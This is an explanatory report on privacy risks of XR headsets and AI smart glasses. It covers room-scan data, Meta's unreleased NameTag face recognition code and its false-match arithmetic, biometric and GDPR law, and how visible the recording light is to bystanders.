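Suppose someone wants to see how an armchair would look in the corner of their living room. De Guzman and colleagues note that a fixed virtual object needs only a point and an orientation, which comes to six numbers. To check whether the chair fits, the headset could also give the app the free width, depth and height at that spot, for a total of nine numbers, or about 36 bytes.

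The seven HoloLens scans took up 39.7 megabytes for about 900 square metres of floor. At that rate, a full scan of a 20-square-metre living room would take up about 0.9 megabytes. This is roughly 24,000 times as much data as the app needs, but still small enough to upload in a moment.

With permission to sense the surroundings, an app on a Vision Pro could get the shape of the sofa, the table and anything else within five metres. On a Quest, it could get labelled furniture and, with a second permission, camera images. Android XR also requires permission before an app can get flat surfaces, depth data and camera images. A furniture shop has a commercial reason to want this data because it could estimate the size of the home, notice a worn sofa and advertise a cot when baby things start to fill a room.

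The headset could handle more of the placement and drawing of virtual objects itself. Apple's RealityKit, a toolkit for 3D graphics, lets an app attach an object to the floor or a table without receiving that surface's location. The system could also hide the part of a virtual chair that is behind a real table, so the app would not need the table's shape.

An app can combine yes-or-no answers into a precise measurement. Suppose the headset told the app only whether an object of a given width would fit. The app could try 2.5 metres, then halve the remaining range after each answer. Nine answers would narrow a five-metre range to about one centimetre. Such a system would also have to limit how often an app can ask, or require the wearer to choose each size.

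Matching the chair to the curtains does require colour. For that, the wearer could share one cropped photograph of the curtains, which discloses much less than live access to the camera.

### Whether permission protects the wearer

A permission request stops an app from secretly scanning a room when the wearer has no reason to expect it. Once the wearer agrees, the request does little to control what the app works out from the scan or who else receives it. Refusing may also mean the armchair app doesn't work. The flatmate whose bedroom is in the background doesn't see the request.

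People also find it hard to judge what a room scan reveals when they have never seen it. Someone sharing a photograph can first check it for private details such as bank letters, but the wearer of a headset normally doesn't see the mesh it makes of the room. Farrukh and colleagues argue that people don't yet regard spatial maps as sensitive because the maps are hard to interpret.

A 2024 survey by Hilda Hadan and colleagues, which asked 464 XR users about 18 scenarios, supports the view that awareness is limited. HCI Games Group's *Privacy Implications of Extended Reality* reports that respondents cared about which data an app collected and how sensitive it was. But many did not realise how detailed sensor data could be (it can include involuntary bodily signs of emotion, for example), so they took a narrower range of steps to protect themselves. Because the respondents already used XR, lack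 of experience with headsets doesn't explain their limited awareness.

*Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) surveyed 1,036 people in Germany about voice assistants in XR. Each person read about one version, which ran in virtual or mixed reality, used fixed voice commands or a language model, and processed speech on the headset, on the user's own server or in a company's cloud. None of these differences had a statistically significant effect on acceptance or concern.

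Average concern about security and privacy, on a five-point scale, was 3.64 for processing on the headset and 3.76 for processing in a company's cloud. With about 345 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a quarter of a point. That is small, given that the choice decides whether a recording leaves the device. The researchers suggest that people may have given up expecting privacy. Another possible explanation is that no respondent saw the two options side by side, so they had little reason to think about where the processing took place.

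Survey respondents also ranked 12 kinds of data from most to least worrying. Location came first, followed by video, audio and images. Body temperature came last. Room scans were not on the list, so the results can't show whether people would connect a scan with location data.

Bozkir and Kasneci recommend clear descriptions for ordinary users, which would help. They also suggest encouraging people to use the technology in daily life, because daily users of generative AI were more accepting. This suggestion is weaker, because people who like AI probably use it more, and people who had owned a headset were less accepting than those who had not. Acceptance is also a poor measure of protection, since a permission screen could raise it by leaving out the risks.

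A better permission screen would show the wearer what the app is about to receive. For a mesh, it could display the outline of the room with the bed and desk labelled, and offer to share only the floor instead. The wearer could then decide based on a picture of their own bedroom rather than the phrase "spatial data".

### Releasing less of the room

*Why Today's Internet Cannot Support Tomorrow's Immersive Experiences* (Han, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where XR researchers concluded that current systems capture and send far more data than most tasks need. They recommend sending only what matters for the task, such as the structure of the scene or the identity of an object. This would save battery and bandwidth, but the smaller message is sometimes more sensitive, because even a ten-byte label like "wheelchair" can reveal a disability.

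The simplest design limits how many shapes an app receives. De Guzman and colleagues gave apps only a fixed number of flat planes. When the wearer revealed the room in pieces with a one-metre radius, the attacker named the wrong place at least half the time with a limit of 11 planes. With a half-metre radius, the limit could rise to 17. They claim that this leaves the attacker no better off than guessing, but a 50% success rate among seven places is more than three times the rate from guessing. They tested only attackers who already had scans of the seven places. An attacker without scans might still recognise a bedroom from a plane the size of a mattress, half a metre above the floor.

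The planes also make the map less accurate. The researchers scored this error as the average of two values: the distance in metres between the real and simplified surfaces, and one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They treated a score of up to 0.2 as acceptable. A floor 20 cm out of place and tilted by 37 degrees would barely pass, though an armchair placed on it would look clearly wrong. With one-metre pieces, few combinations met both the privacy target and this generous limit on error. The researchers expected users to notice little difference in most apps, but left testing this with users to later work.

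VisGuardian detects sensitive objects in each camera frame and covers them before an app receives the video. The wearer can then reveal or hide a whole group at once, such as all the screens or everything that belongs in an office. In a test with 24 people in a staged home, controlling objects by group was faster than using a privacy slider or choosing them one by one. VisGuardian took 14 milliseconds on the headset and used 1.7% more battery an hour, although it ran at only four frames a second.

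Its detector is much less impressive, finding only 53.6% of the objects it should have covered in ordinary photo collections. The paper's abstract reports a detection score of 0.67, but the results table gives 0.60 for that measure and 0.67 for precision, the share of detections that were correct. A larger model found 61% but was about five times slower on a server. In one description of the cover, the software takes a still image of the object at the moment of detection and pastes it over the object. This would hide later messages on a phone, but a letter that was readable in the still image would stay readable.

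*A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (2025) describes software that lets wearers tap an object to remove it from the view they share with colleagues. It runs at 20 or more frames a second. Removing a medicine cabinet from the view looks less suspicious than covering it with a black box. But the software needs a depth camera and a graphics processor, so glasses would probably have to send the original view to another computer. The software also has to invent what was behind the object, and a colleague giving instructions from the shared view could mistake an invented patch of floor for a clear path.

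## Face recognition for smart glasses: Meta's NameTag

Face recognition would let AI glasses name the people in front of the wearer. Meta built much of a face recognition system, known inside the company as NameTag, into the phone app for its glasses. It never switched NameTag on for customers, and it deleted most of the code in June 2026, a day after WIRED reported on the system. Meta has since said it is still considering face recognition.

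### Facebook's photo tags and the I-XRAY demonstration

In 2010 Facebook began suggesting names for faces in uploaded photos. Its software converted each face into a faceprint, a list of numbers, and compared it with those of the uploader's friends. Illinois users sued in 2015 because Facebook had not obtained their written consent. The case settled for $650 million, with final approval in February 2021, as the law firm Loevy (2026) recounts in a newer complaint about Meta's use of voice recordings.

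Facebook closed the system that November and deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to Weeks in *Meta’s plan to launch facial recognition while we’re distracted*. Weeks adds that Meta kept DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system. Meta could therefore compute new faceprints from the photos it still had, so deleting the old ones did not prevent a return to face recognition. In 2024, the Texas Attorney General secured $1.4 billion from Meta for capturing Texans' biometric data without the authorisation that state law requires.

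In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that smart glasses could identify strangers without help from Meta. Their demonstration, I-XRAY, sent video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, where software ran the faces through a public face search engine. A language model then read the resulting web pages and picked out a likely name and other personal details. The students did not release their code.

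The glasses supplied only the video. The language model did the reading, which had previously taken a person some time for each face. I-XRAY searched the open web, whereas the NameTag code searched a store of faces on the wearer's phone. A ban on NameTag would therefore leave I-XRAY's method available, though few people would take the trouble to assemble it.

### From the February report to the September lawsuit

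On 13 February 2026 the New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to add face recognition to its glasses, possibly within the year. One memo proposed launching the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups that might attack the plan would be busy with other concerns. Meta said it was still thinking through its options.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and nine states the same day, urging them to block the plan. On 17 March senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta would obtain consent from every bystander and whether it would match faces to Facebook and Instagram profiles. They also asked how long Meta would keep the data and whether the Department of Homeland Security would get any of it (Senator Markey's office, 2026).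 In a letter that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) published that month, 64 organisations opposed the feature outright.

WIRED reported on 4 June that the Meta AI app had contained core parts of NameTag since January, and that a May version renamed the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met" (summarised in Horne, 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, far more than the number of glasses Meta has sold, partly because the app is also an ordinary chatbot. Most of those phones therefore probably had no glasses to capture faces. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined the app itself and confirmed that it contained the code. EFF also calls the code "active", which goes further than the evidence for ordinary users'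 phones.

Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels said that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and that the company had made no final decision. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said "the feature does not exist". Stone's statement is defensible if "feature" means a finished product that customers can use, but it describes the software poorly, since an outside researcher had already run the software from start to finish.

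The version that Meta released on 5 June had neither the face recognition software nor the folder for unidentified faces. The few remnants included a debug label and a dead link to a recognised person's profile. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reports that Meta denied any connection between the timing of the removal and WIRED's story. Meta did not answer when WIRED asked whether it had planned it beforehand.

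Later that month, WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* described a licence for software from Rank One Computing, a Denver company that earns about 80% of its revenue from government clients. Meta had used the software in a test version of the app. The licence covers up to 10 million faceprints, far more than anyone would need to recognise their friends. Meta would not explain the limit, which could reflect plans for a much larger search or may just be a standard licence size.

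Meta has kept making the case for face recognition since then. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said Meta was exploring the feature for blind people and people with memory problems. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent filing, made public in August, for a system that would recognise the guests at a dinner party, save a clip whenever one of them did something, and assemble a highlight reel. Companies patent many things they never sell, but this system would have to analyse video of the whole evening to find the highlights, whereas identifying one person at the wearer's request takes only a moment of video.

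A class action followed on 4 September. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photos without consent to train and test NameTag, but the plaintiffs have yet to prove this.

There was no sign of a launch by early December, and no rival appears to have announced a comparable feature. The face blurring on Samsung's glasses would make it harder to add face recognition to the same system, although Samsung could still run face recognition on the picture before blurring it.

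### How the software recognised a face

The most detailed account comes from a security researcher who writes as Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*. Buchodi took the Android app from an ordinary account, started the recognition code by hand and gave it a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. The app then worked through these steps:

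1. A small model found the face in the picture.
2. A second model cropped the face and lined it up in a standard position.
3. A third model, at 96 megabytes by far the largest, converted the crop into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers.
4. The app compared this faceprint with those in a database on the phone, where each stored face pointed to a person's record.
5. If it found a match, the phone displayed "Person recognized" and the name.
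6. If it found none, the app saved the crop and the faceprint in a folder called NameTagsPending.

Training teaches the third model to give similar numbers to two pictures of the same person and different numbers to pictures of different people. The individual numbers don't correspond to features such as the width of the nose. The app scales each faceprint to a length of 1, which makes the comparison in step 4 simple. For faceprints a and b:

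similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈b₂₀₄₈

Identical faceprints score 1, and those of unrelated people usually score near 0. If faceprints had only two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Developers choose a threshold above which the software treats two faces as the same person. Raising it makes the software miss more friends, for example when they turn away or stand in poor light, while lowering it makes the software give more strangers a friend's name.

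Buchodi ran the test twice. With an empty database, the app saved Foucault's face as pending and showed no alert. With one faceprint in the database, it showed the alert "Recognized Michel Foucault" and saved nothing. This shows that the parts worked together, but a test with one portrait can't show how accurate the feature would be on a street. Buchodi also saw no sign of the feature on the ordinary account, and the screen the alert was meant to open did not exist in that version.

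The pending folder is the most troubling part of the design. Buchodi reads its name as "faces pending a name" and notes that such files would let someone identify people retroactively. The files also survived a phone restart. A faceprint is 8,192 bytes, so a wearer who passed 1,000 strangers a day would collect about 3 gigabytes of faceprints in a year, plus the pictures, which a modern phone has room to store. Meta did not tell WIRED how long the app would have kept these files or whether it would ever have sent them to Meta's servers.

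### What storage on the phone protects

Keeping faceprints on the phone has advantages. A thief who broke into Meta's servers would not find them, and the police could not ask Meta to search everyone's faces at once. If the data never left the phone, Meta could not use it to track a bystander from one wearer's glasses to another's. The app also kept the pending files in a folder that other apps could not normally open.

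None of this protects the bystander from the wearer, the person most likely to misuse a name. Someone else who can unlock the phone, such as a controlling partner, might also see the results. Police who seized a phone after a protest could find the faces of people who had stood near its owner, and the file dates could suggest when. Buchodi found the pending files stored unencrypted in the app's folder, so their protection would depend on the phone's general security. A leaked faceprint would be as hard to replace as leaked movement data.

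The files might not have stayed only on the phone, because the app could already read them and an update could have made it upload them. The database of known people sat inside Meta's system for synchronising data between devices, in an area that Buchodi says Meta designed to fill remotely. Buchodi did not see Meta send any identities to the test account. But Meta's assurance that it is "not building a central face database" leaves open where the names on the phone would come from. The wearer might type them in, or they might come from Facebook and Instagram profiles, a possibility the senators had asked about in March.

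### How often the glasses would name the wrong person

Suppose, as an illustration, that a wearer passes 1,000 strangers in a day and has 300 faces stored on the phone. The software makes 300,000 comparisons, one for each pair of stranger and stored face. If one comparison in a million between different people produces a false match, the wearer can expect 0.3 false matches a day, or about two a week. A million such wearers would together get 300,000 wrong names a day.

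One wearer might find that tolerable, since fewer than 2% of alerts would be wrong if the glasses also correctly recognised 20 acquaintances a day. But at one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the wearer would get 30 wrong alerts a day and 20 right ones, and would do better to ignore them all.

The number of stored faces matters just as much. With 10 million stored faces, the limit in the Rank One licence, the same walk would involve 10 billion comparisons. A false-match rate of one in a million would then produce 10,000 false matches, or ten for every stranger. Naming strangers from a large database therefore requires a far lower false-match rate than recognising friends.

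A false match rate of one in a million is realistic for good software with good pictures. In continuing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best algorithms at that setting miss fewer than one genuine match in a hundred when they compare visa photos. People sit still and face the camera for those photos, whereas pictures from glasses are closer to the ones Meta's face blurring failed on. There seem to be no public measurements of NameTag's accuracy, and the senators were right to ask whether Meta tests for errors across demographic groups.

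Error rates also differ between groups. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, with particularly high rates for people from East Asia and parts of Africa. The best algorithms have improved since then. Still, a hundredfold difference would turn 0.3 false matches a day into 30, so a wearer in Nairobi or Seoul could get far more false matches than the average wearer. Strangers in the wearer's neighbourhood may also resemble the wearer's friends in age and ancestry, or be their siblings, which makes false matches more likely.

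### Friends in the room, and strangers in the street

Bosworth says the question blind people most often ask Meta to answer is "who's in the room with me?", meaning people they already know. He says a group of veterans with brain injuries similarly asked to be told who they are talking to and how they know that person. Bosworth is promoting a product, so his account is weak evidence of how many people want this. But the need is easy to believe, since a blind person often has to wait for a friend to speak before recognising them. Even the three senators accept that the technology may offer blind people real benefits.

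A false match is also riskiest for these users, since a blind wearer can't look at the person to check the name and someone with memory loss may have no reason to doubt it. It would be safer for them if the glasses said "this may be Anna" and gave no name when the match score was close to the threshold.

The senators mainly object that a wearer could pass thousands of people in a day and link their faces to names or workplaces within seconds, which would help stalkers. This argument is strong against a system like I-XRAY, or one that searches Instagram, but weaker against a database that contains only the wearer's friends, because the glasses could not name anyone else.

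But many stalkers know their victims. A man looking for his former wife probably has hundreds of pictures of her. If he could add one to his collection, his glasses could alert him whenever she came into view, even in a crowd where he would have missed her. The senators asked how Meta would verify that everyone in a wearer's collection had agreed to be included. A photograph doesn't prove consent, but Meta could require each person to confirm from their own phone, and to confirm again every few months. Some people with memory loss would find this a nuisance, and it would exclude friends without a smartphone.

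Protesters face a related risk, because an activist or a police officer could load photographs of known opponents and walk through a crowd until the glasses recognised one. The senators point out that federal agencies already use face recognition on people at lawful protests, and EFF cites Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration agents carry on their phones. Glasses would be less conspicuous than a phone held up to someone's face and would leave both hands free. The civil liberties groups also worry more broadly that people may stay away from a protest, a clinic or a place of worship if anyone there could name them.

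Glasses can announce friends to a blind wearer without the pending folder. They have to compute a faceprint for each stranger to establish that the stranger is not a friend, but they can delete it a fraction of a second later. Keeping it makes more sense for a person with memory loss, who may want to attach a name to someone they met that morning. Even then, the wearer could save that one face during the conversation, after asking the other person. The version of NameTag that Buchodi tested saved every unmatched face automatically, which is hard to reconcile with Bosworth's account of a tool for recognising people the wearer knows.

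### Biometric law in Illinois, Texas and the EU

Face recognition raises different legal questions from ordinary filming, because several laws treat a faceprint as more sensitive than the photograph it came from. Illinois, Texas and Washington have separate biometric privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026).

| | Illinois | Texas | EU |
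|---|---|---|---|
| What the company needs | Written notice, a written release and a public retention policy | Notice and consent before capture for a commercial purpose | Usually explicit consent |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone affected can sue | Only the attorney general | Data protection authorities and people affected |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one | $25,000 per violation | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

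Illinois poses the greatest risk of private lawsuits. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of face geometry but not photographs. Passers-by, unlike wearers, could not sign a release in the app. Facebook faced the same problem with non-users who appeared in other people's photos. In 2022 a federal judge agreed with Meta that getting consent from all of them would be absurd, as Biometric Update reported, but he did not free the company from its duty to publish a retention policy.

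In 2024, an appeals court ruled for Meta in that case for a different reason, finding that the data Facebook computed from non-users' faces could not identify them. Facebook had discarded that data when it found no match. NameTag's pending files would be harder to defend this way, because the app kept each faceprint in the format it used for identification, next to a picture of the face.

Meta's best argument might be that the faceprints were on the wearer's phone, so Meta never collected them. A state appeals court accepted a similar argument from Apple in 2022 about Face ID, which unlocks a phone. The argument is less secure now. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge let three classes of iPhone users sue together over face recognition in Apple's Photos app. That ruling does not decide whether Apple broke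 the law. The classes also consist of the phones' users, so a win for them might not settle the rights of passers-by.

This question mostly doesn't arise in the September lawsuit over NameTag, which concerns photos that people uploaded to Facebook and Instagram. If Meta computed faceprints from those photos to train its models, it presumably did so on its own computers. The plaintiffs still have to show that Meta computed faceprints, because the Illinois definition excludes the photos themselves.

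**Texas** does not let individuals sue under its biometric law, but its attorney general, Ken Paxton, has used it aggressively. In May he opened an investigation into Meta's glasses, including whether they collect records of face geometry without consent, according to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns*. He has not yet sued. The National Law Review calls mass collection of faces by a consumer device an obvious target for enforcement. Meta sells the glasses, and the 2024 settlement also concerned software that helped people name their friends. Both facts would weaken any argument by Meta that a wearer who wants to recognise a friend has no commercial purpose.

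The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts biometric data that identifies a person in the same protected category as health data. It exempts purely personal or household activity, which might cover wearing the glasses at a family dinner but is much less likely to cover wearing them on a walk through town. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that a home security camera lost the exemption because it also filmed a public street. The exemption would not protect Meta if Meta decided how and why the glasses process faces. Meta would then need a legal justification for scanning each passer-by, and getting explicit consent from all of them is not practical.

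The EU's AI Act adds little protection against a wearer who recognises people from a private collection of faces. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. This ban is relevant to the kind of search engine I-XRAY relied on, but not to a collection that the wearer builds one face at a time. The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement.

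## The recording light and the consent of bystanders

Even without face recognition, AI glasses can film people who don't know a camera is pointing at them. The only built-in warning on Meta's camera glasses is a small white light on the front of the frame. Bystanders can't agree to or object to a recording unless they see that light and know what it means.

### What the light signals

In September 2026 Hamburg's data protection authority, which handles Meta's services within Germany, published a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Its staff took the first-generation model apart and observed the recording light on the second-generation model. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) reports that the first-generation light flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo, and alternates between dim and bright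 during a video. The second-generation light goes completely dark between flashes during a video, which makes it somewhat easier to notice.

When the wearer asks Meta AI about something in view, the light on first-generation glasses glows only dimly, and the light on second-generation glasses stays off. Bystanders therefore see a bright light when the wearer records a video that may never leave the wearer's phone, but a dim light or none when a picture goes to Meta's servers, where contractors may look at it.

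The wearer's voice is then the main clue that a camera is involved. Someone who hears "Hey Meta, what does that sign say?" could guess this if they know the product. According to YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026), the third-generation glasses, on sale since 23 September, have a button for the assistant. Wearers may therefore no longer need the wake phrase.

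### Whether people notice and understand it

Two German authorities disagree about how easily bystanders can see the recording light. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, inspected several Ray-Ban Meta models at various distances and in different lighting, and concluded that a bystander could clearly recognise a recording from up to five metres away (Nicolaus, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, 2026). Staff at the Hamburg authority found the light hard to see in many settings, especially in sunshine, and reliable only for people close to the glasses and looking almost straight at them.

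Neither inspection settles whether bystanders notice the light. The Bundesnetzagentur has not published its records, and Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, notes that Hamburg's report leaves the distances and angles unclear. An official inspecting the light also knows where to look. A better test would be to seat people in a café near someone wearing the glasses, give them something else to do, and ask afterwards whether anyone had filmed them.

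Even five metres gives people little time, because two people walking towards each other at an ordinary pace cover that distance in about two seconds. The camera also has a longer range than the light. At ten metres, a face 16 cm wide would be about 37 pixels wide in a picture with 4,000 pixels across a 100-degree field of view, which is probably enough for a friend to recognise the person.

Wearers doubt that the recording light alerts bystanders. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research, describes a study in which 15 wearers kept diaries for two weeks. They said that glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity with the glasses made the light hard for others to notice or interpret, so wearers had to explain it themselves. These are wearers' impressions, and the study did not measure how many bystanders saw the light. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), which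 analysed YouTube videos, found similar complaints from owners, who called the white light too subtle in daylight and said people expect a recording light to be red.

People can also notice a light without understanding it. Snapchat's Spectacles, an earlier pair of camera glasses, had a ring of lights that turned on during recording. In *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019), one owner said that most clips of people showed them asking "What's that light?"

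A physical shutter would be clearer than a light. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites work by Koelle and colleagues in which participants strongly preferred shutters to lights. A closed shutter shows that the camera is blocked, whereas a light that looks unlit may be broken or covered while the camera is recording. But a shutter doesn't block the microphones, and a wearer would have to open it before asking a question about the surroundings.

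### Covert filming and Meta's response

The best-documented harm comes from men who film women and post the videos. In October 2025, the news site 404 Media found Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that showed men wearing Meta's glasses entering massage parlours and soliciting the workers for sex. Cole also describes a BBC report from January 2026 about a woman whose phone number appeared with a video of her. She received a barrage of calls, and men who had seen the video stalked her at work. In Germany, the broadcaster SWR documented two cases in which men allegedly filmed women in secret, one by the Alster in Hamburg and one at Munich's Oktoberfest.

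Police and prosecutors have begun to act. YAC News, a campaigning outlet, reports that the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime division confirmed several investigations in September into men who filmed women in the street and posted the clips on TikTok. It also lists arrests in Spain and Japan and a charge in Boston. These cases are a poor measure of how common covert filming is, because people who never notice the camera can't report it.

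The massage parlour workers were probably indoors, close to the wearer and facing him, where the light is easiest to see. A brighter light might not have helped them much, since a worker who noticed it would still have had to confront a customer. The men may also have disabled the light, which Cole reports some owners have been doing for years.

Meta prohibits tampering with the light, and its software is supposed to block recording when something covers it, but Hamburg's investigators got around this safeguard. In July 2026 Meta said it would disable the camera if someone tampered with the light (Moon, 2026, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*). An update announced in August was meant to close a loophole that let people record with the light covered (Bell, 2026, *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*). TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new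 firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* found that the update worked, so this part of Hamburg's report is probably out of date. The update does not make a working light easier to see in the sun.

Meta has also tried to make harassment videos less rewarding. According to Yildirim, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in July that the platform would ban users who post glasses footage of themselves harassing or pranking people. The ban only takes effect after someone has filmed and posted a video, and it doesn't apply to TikTok. Meta also sells audio-only glasses for $349, but anyone who wants to film strangers can still buy a camera model.

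### When the GDPR applies to a wearer

If a wearer's recording falls under the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity, the GDPR does not require the wearer to notify bystanders, though other laws, such as those against voyeurism, still apply. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the service.

The leading case is a 2014 ruling on a home security camera. František Ryneš, a Czech man, had mounted the camera under the eaves of his house after attacks on his family and home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In 2007 someone broke one of his windows with a catapult, and Ryneš gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them challenged the recording's legality.

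The EU's Court of Justice denied Ryneš the exemption because the camera pointed outwards from his private surroundings. His good reason for filming didn't affect that decision, but it could still help justify the filming, because data protection law allows some processing without consent when a person has a legitimate interest, such as protecting their family.

Publishing a recording to an unlimited audience also takes it outside the exemption. The court confirmed this in 2019 in the case of Sergejs Buivids, who filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. A wearer who posts a stranger's face publicly on Instagram is in much the same position.

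Applied literally, the Ryneš ruling could bring almost any tourist's photo of a busy square under the GDPR. The dispute is therefore whether AI glasses are more like a tourist's phone or a security camera. The law firm Noerr, in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, argues that the GDPR's household exemption covers purely private use of socially accepted camera technology. Hamburg's data protection authority compares a commuter whose AI assistant can analyse strangers to someone wearing a body camera.

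Noerr's argument is stronger for a single photo that the wearer takes and keeps. Hamburg's is stronger for a live session in the street, and for pictures sent to a company that uses them for its own purposes. The Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on smart glasses yet. Hamburg's reading would lead to roughly these results:

| What the wearer does | Does the exemption cover the wearer? | Who is responsible for bystanders' data? |
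|---|---|---|
| Films a birthday at home and keeps the video | Yes | The GDPR places no duties on the wearer |
| Secretly films strangers on a tram | No | The wearer |
| Asks Meta AI about strangers on the tram | Usually not | The wearer, and Meta for its own processing |
| Posts the tram video publicly | No | The wearer, and the platform for its own processing |
| Uses Meta AI with AI training switched on | No, even at home | The wearer and Meta jointly, for the training data |

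### Who owes notice, and what it must include

Hamburg's authority treats the wearer as a controller because the wearer decides whether to use the camera and where to point it. When Meta trains its AI on what the camera captures, the authority considers Meta and the wearer joint controllers. It relies partly on the 2019 Fashion ID ruling, which held an online shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data through Facebook's "Like" button, but not for what Facebook did with the data later. By the same logic, a wearer could be responsible for sending a stranger's picture to Meta, but not for everything Meta does with it.

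According to PPC Land, Meta has trained on European users' interactions with its AI since May 2025 unless they object. Many wearers could therefore be joint controllers without knowing it. They could avoid this by opting out, but a bystander cannot tell whether they have.

A controller needs a legal basis to process bystanders' data, and consent is hard to get from passers-by because they have to give it before the processing starts. The main alternative, legitimate interest, requires that the controller has a genuine interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the bystander's interests do not outweigh it. Hamburg's data protection authority expects bystanders' interests to prevail in most everyday situations, because they may not know about the recording. It sees a possible exception for blind and partially sighted wearers who use the glasses to find their way or identify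 objects. For AI training, it finds that neither consent nor legitimate interest is a realistic basis for processing the data of uninvolved bystanders.

Bystanders are also entitled to be informed. Mondaq's *New CJEU decision on body-worn cameras and the duty to inform* describes a case the Court of Justice decided in December 2025, about ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wore body cameras. The transport company argued that passengers did not actively provide data, so the rules for data obtained indirectly should apply. Those rules can allow a controller to wait up to a month before informing people, and excuse it if informing them would take disproportionate effort. The court held that a body camera collects data directly from the person it films, so that person must be informed at the time of filming.

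When someone is filmed, they need to know at least who is filming and why. A shop with a fixed camera can put this on a sign and give the details elsewhere. Even someone who clearly sees a white recording light can't learn from it who is filming or why. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) reports that, according to Hamburg's data protection authority, wearers would have to add pictograms or speak to people. On a tram, speaking to people could mean a new announcement at every stop. The authority concludes that recording people outside the wearer's close friends and family will rarely be lawful.

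### Guidance, sales bans and places that forbid cameras

Most regulators have so far offered advice. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* notes that guidance from Norway and France mainly relies on the public to tell people about recordings, avoid filming intimate situations and look out for other people's glasses. This advice does little to protect people from a wearer who ignores it. The *Thematic dossier* (2026) from Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, also addresses the duties of manufacturers, suppliers and professional users.

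Firmer action has public support, at least in France, where CNIL's *Smart glasses* reports that 67% of 2,128 adults surveyed in January 2026 saw smart glasses as a risk to privacy. Pressure on Meta has also worked before. It made the recording light larger after the Irish regulator criticised the one on the 2021 model.

Germany could go further and stop sales. Its law bans devices that are disguised as everyday objects and intended for secret recording, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, according to Notebookcheck. The Bundesnetzagentur used this ban in 2017 against Cayla, a talking doll. It sees no grounds for banning Meta's glasses because it considers the light clearly visible. But its inspection, as described to the press, concerned recordings, so it does not address Hamburg's finding that the second-generation light stays off when the wearer asks the assistant a question.

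Campaigners are also taking legal action. In August the human rights organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, and called for a ban on sales of the second-generation Wayfarer (HateAid, *Big Brother is watching*, 2026). In November Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued the company that sells the Ray-Ban glasses and opened proceedings against Meta, according to iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026). Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, has said an outright ban could be possible (Carey, *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*, 2026).

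Bans in particular places often need no new law. US federal rules already prohibit courtroom photography during criminal proceedings, and England has banned photography in court since 1925. France's 2018 ban on pupils' phones in schools also covers other electronic communication devices, which probably include AI glasses. The US immigration agency ICE, whose officers had worn Meta's glasses on operations, has since banned them, according to Nicolaus.

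These bans are hard to enforce because the glasses look much like ordinary ones, which also makes them good for covert filming. HateAid argues that the second-generation Wayfarer is almost impossible to tell from the version without a camera, so a teacher or court guard would have to inspect every similar pair. Someone whose AI glasses have prescription lenses may also be unable to see properly without them.

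### Alternatives to a light

Blurring everyone who has not agreed to a recording would protect people who never notice the glasses. In 2023 Matthew Corbett and colleagues tested a system called BystandAR with 16 participants. It used a headset wearer's gaze and voice to identify the people the wearer was talking to, and hid everyone else. The system protected 98% of bystanders and left 96% of conversation partners visible, without sending unprotected pictures to another device.

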